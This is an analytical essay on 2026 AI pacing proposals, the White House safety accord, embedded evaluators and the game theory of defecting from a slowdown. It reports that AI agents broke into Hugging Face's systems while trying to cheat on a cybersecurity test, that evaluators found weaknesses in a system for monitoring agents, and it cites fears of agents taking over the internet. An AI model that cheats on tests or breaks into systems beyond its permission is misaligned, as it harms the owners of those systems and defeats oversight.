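Anthropic made its offer in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about the possibility that AI systems will soon design their own successors. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It wrote that others might not, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. It added that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" because a developer that continues while others pause could take the lead. Anthropic wrote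 that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it did not specify any of them.

OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and the French developer Mistral gave no immediate reply, according to the newspaper Dawn.

The offer protects Anthropic from being the only company to stop, but it gives nobody a reason to stop first. Suppose A, B and C are all racing, with the payoffs used earlier and a discount factor of 0.9. If A holds back for one period, it earns 0 instead of 1. If B and C then join it, A earns 3 instead of 1 in every later period, a gain worth 18 today. If A can resume racing without further loss, going first is therefore worthwhile when it sees more than about a 6 percent chance that the others will follow. In practice, A would also lose ground it might never recover, so it would need better odds. Anthropic thought that one company pausing alone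 would mainly change who was in front.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the offer came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. Skeptics thought Anthropic might be trying to draw regulators' attention to the most advanced AI while continuing to race toward it. A company risks little by making an offer that nobody is likely to accept, so the offer alone is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if others accepted.

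### A breach in July and a plan in September

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for its new capabilities. No rival is known to have paused training in response.

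The employees' statement from the same month put pressure on the companies but did not bind them. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

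His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow anything down. The second step would set a limit, but it depends on companies that had not agreed to any limit.

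Altman promised on the same day, September 12, to give evaluators the same kind of access. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that he and Amodei also publicly agreed that AI development needed to slow down. The blogger thezvi wrote in *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a group to set safety standards, and that Meta, xAI and Nvidia actively opposed it.

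### The White House accord

All six of those companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. President Trump signed it too. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general.

The accord is one page long, and thezvi reproduces it in full. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should:

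- monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well
- choose an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time".

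The voluntary AI safety accord between Trump and six tech companies contains no penalty, and it does not specify what would count as a breach, who would decide, or how a company could leave. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) likewise reports that the accord sets no consequences for breaches. When a reporter asked Trump whether it was binding, he said he thought it was "morally binding". The accord also does not mention pausing, computing power or the speed of development, so a company could develop AI as fast as possible and still comply.

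Even the four steps leave each company a lot of discretion. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor and no single method of testing. A developer could therefore look for a lenient auditor. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could "define what counts as safety".

A board committee may also do little. OpenAI already had one before the Hugging Face incident, according to thezvi, but the committee either did not hear about the problems or did not act on them. At Philadelphia Electric, a blunt letter to the board led to a change of leadership, but the regulator had already shut down the reactors.

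The regular meetings may prove more useful. Thezvi considers them close to an antitrust waiver in practice because the White House has endorsed them, though they give no formal protection. Companies could also use them to explain conduct that looks like cheating, as refiners did at the Sugar Institute's weekly meetings, but they would first need rules specific enough to show what counts as cheating.

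On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA, each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the same six companies set these dates.

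The accord's deadlines make part of it easy to check, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether Meta has named an auditor. But the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline. At the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He did not describe any powers they would have.

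The companies may still fear the government. In June it took two of Anthropic's models offline with an order about foreign users, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI developers. A company that promised an audit and never had one might also face a claim that it misled its customers. These threats come from officials and courts and don't require a rival to punish anyone.

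### What embedded evaluators were promised

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a developer for an extended period. Amodei promised them "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Their job is to check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave.

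He also said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article, cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still privately asking for strict control over publication as late as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

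On October 15, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, were working inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, of which METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The terms vary widely:

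| Evaluator | Access | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Office, company hardware, and systems roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | A narrow question | Only with Anthropic's approval |
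| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | OpenAI chooses the staff and can withhold some information | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |

METR's position at Anthropic comes close to the original promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi says OpenAI's agreements do not meet Altman's pledge, but considers its chosen partners credible. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

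Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. Mother Jones' parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the article mainly criticizes terms that the companies published. OpenAI approves each member of the research team in many cases, and it admits that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

The evaluators can at least disclose some of the restrictions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Similarly, METR can publicly object to Anthropic's redactions.

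Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another problem. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no embedded evaluator should have other significant business with the developer it assesses. Anthropic's own conditions include that evaluators not depend on it financially, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that condition.

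### Why evaluators cannot enforce an agreement

Evaluators do find problems. In March, a METR employee found several weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its agents and had found new weaknesses.

An evaluator that finds A has exceeded a limit can only tell A's managers or, as far as its contract allows, the public. It cannot stop the training run, fine A, or make B and C respond. The engineers inside Peach Bottom had no more power than this, but they succeeded because they could go to a regulator that could close the plant. AI evaluators have no regulator with a clear duty to act on their reports.

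The evaluators also check whether a company follows its own practices, because the companies have not agreed on a common limit. If they did, evaluators would have to report much faster, since cheating is more attractive when it takes longer to detect. Apollo's assessment lasts four months.

They would also need enough staff. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or missed key details, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers.

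Protecting trade secrets makes it harder to compare companies. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. Evaluators and developers have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A company would gain little from knowing that a rival's evaluator was satisfied if its own evaluator applied a different standard.

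### Exceptions for a rival's conduct

Some developers' safety policies have allowed them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without any. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 contained a similar exception, under which Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

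An exception like this could work as a threat. If A knows that B and C will respond to weaker safeguards by weakening theirs, A may expect to gain nothing from weakening its own. In the worked example with a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 to A. If A defects, it earns 5 now, followed by either 1 per period if the others respond or 5 per period if they never do. A is deterred only if it thinks the chance of a response is at least 56 percent. If a policy says only that a company "may" respond, after an investigation of unknown length, A could easily put the chance lower than that.

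The response must also hurt A. If B and C kept stricter safeguards than A, as OpenAI promised to do, A would keep part of its advantage. If that left A earning more than about 2.8 per period, the response would not deter A even if it were certain to happen.

The exception can also be read as giving B an excuse to follow the first defector. B saves time and money by relaxing its safeguards, so it has a motive to decide that A's safeguards are not "comparable". C can then cite both companies to justify relaxing its own. The wording fits this reading better, since a company that wanted to deter rivals would make its response certain and harmful to them. The requirement to announce any change limits the abuse, and some companies might have refused to adopt a policy without an exception. Anthropic's promise to seek regulation comes closest to a real threat, because regulation could stop A from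 profiting by its breach.

A developer may not need an exception, because it can rewrite its policy. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety standards, including the warning signs to test for, by the time a model reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections but without those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old promise and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. No competitor is known to have penalized it.

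### Anthropic's delay and its rivals' response

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Smaller-scale research would continue.

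These were the year's first commitments in which a developer deliberately gave up time as part of a pacing plan. The direct effect is probably small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The delay could matter more as an invitation for rivals to delay too. In the earlier calculation, one period of restraint was worthwhile if it had even a small chance of persuading the others to join. But Anthropic did not make the delay depend on what its rivals do, so OpenAI would lose nothing by ignoring it and might gain six weeks.

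OpenAI does not appear to have announced a matching delay by early December, but only a few days had passed, so this proves little. Its lawyers may have advised against replying publicly, because the subscribers suing the companies treat earlier replies to Amodei as evidence of an illegal agreement.

OpenAI canceled the release of a model over safety concerns in September, the day before the White House accord, according to a BBC report cited by MercoPress. The other companies are not known to have held back a model in return. They also did not visibly punish OpenAI when its evaluators received less access than Altman had promised.

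Amodei argues that good examples also spread through recruiting. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and recruits people who like it, and those recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The spread of embedded evaluators partly supports him. Altman matched Anthropic's promise immediately, and the accord followed within three weeks. But companies were slower to adopt the practice than to promise it. Imitation also works best for measures that help a company recruit staff or win customers, and a long delay in releasing better models may do neither.

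### Developers outside the commitments

The accord covers six American companies and no Chinese or European developers. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder, and the head of the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

People who doubt that American companies can slow down usually cite China. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE that without ironclad verification, competing countries could ignore a pause and take the lead. He thought private data centers and algorithm research would be far harder to track than nuclear facilities.

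In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers have time to hold back if an outsider is far enough behind. According to thezvi, Amodei similarly argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten chip controls, which would slow the outsiders down.

This makes the third step of his plan harder. China's government has long condemned American chip controls as an attempt to contain the country. A Chinese developer could reasonably see a joint slowdown as a way to make the American lead permanent, especially if the people proposing it also want to cut off its supply of chips. Chinese companies might still agree to a limit that applied equally to everyone, but they would have to trust inspectors who could see their secrets.

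The US and Chinese governments have taken only small steps. In September they agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after meeting President Xi in November but gave no details. China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". A hotline can help with monitoring, but neither government has announced a limit that it could help monitor.

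Open-weight models are harder to bring into an agreement. A developer can stop releasing them but cannot recall the copies that people already have. The accord calls for companies to monitor their models during deployment, but a company cannot monitor copies running on someone else's computers.

Some defenders of open models see the safety proposals as an attack on competition. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* objects to Amodei's proposal to let the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. It compares this to established drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for any generic drug to reach the market. The comparison is a fair warning about who writes the tests, but it does not show that a model that fails them is safe to release.

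### Promises, laws and the case for speed

People who favor voluntary coordination think the companies know the technology best and have good reasons to make it safe. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and one "that the whole industry could come to" (NDTV Profit, *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'*, 2026).

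Zuckerberg's point has some merit, since three companies that had opposed a more ambitious standards group signed the accord. But they may have signed because it required so little. Before signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

Supporters of legislation reply that companies will not hold themselves to rules that cost them money. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Jeannie Paterson, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, warned that self-regulation could produce "only minimal safeguards".

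Amodei belongs partly to this group. He wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and sets speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He would let states set stricter rules, and he would keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed the law.

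A law would bind even companies that refuse to promise anything, and it would not depend on rivals to punish a defector. It could still be too weak. Thezvi doubts that lawmakers can define a risk report that a determined company could not game, or that audits will have "teeth". A regulator would need the power to stop a training run, and it would have to use that power against some of the country's most valuable companies.

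Opponents of slowing down care most about who finishes first. At the White House event, Trump said the contest would have "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the race cannot slow down because Anthropic's proposal amounts to an extremely complex form of arms control.

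Amodei also rejected a pause in November, writing that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In June, Anthropic had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The two positions are compatible if he was thinking of a pause without China, but he did not say whether he would support one that China joined.

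If Trump is right that there will be no second place, rivals would have to detect and stop a breach before anyone won the race. The 2026 commitments gave evaluators some chance of detecting a breach but made no one responsible for stopping it.
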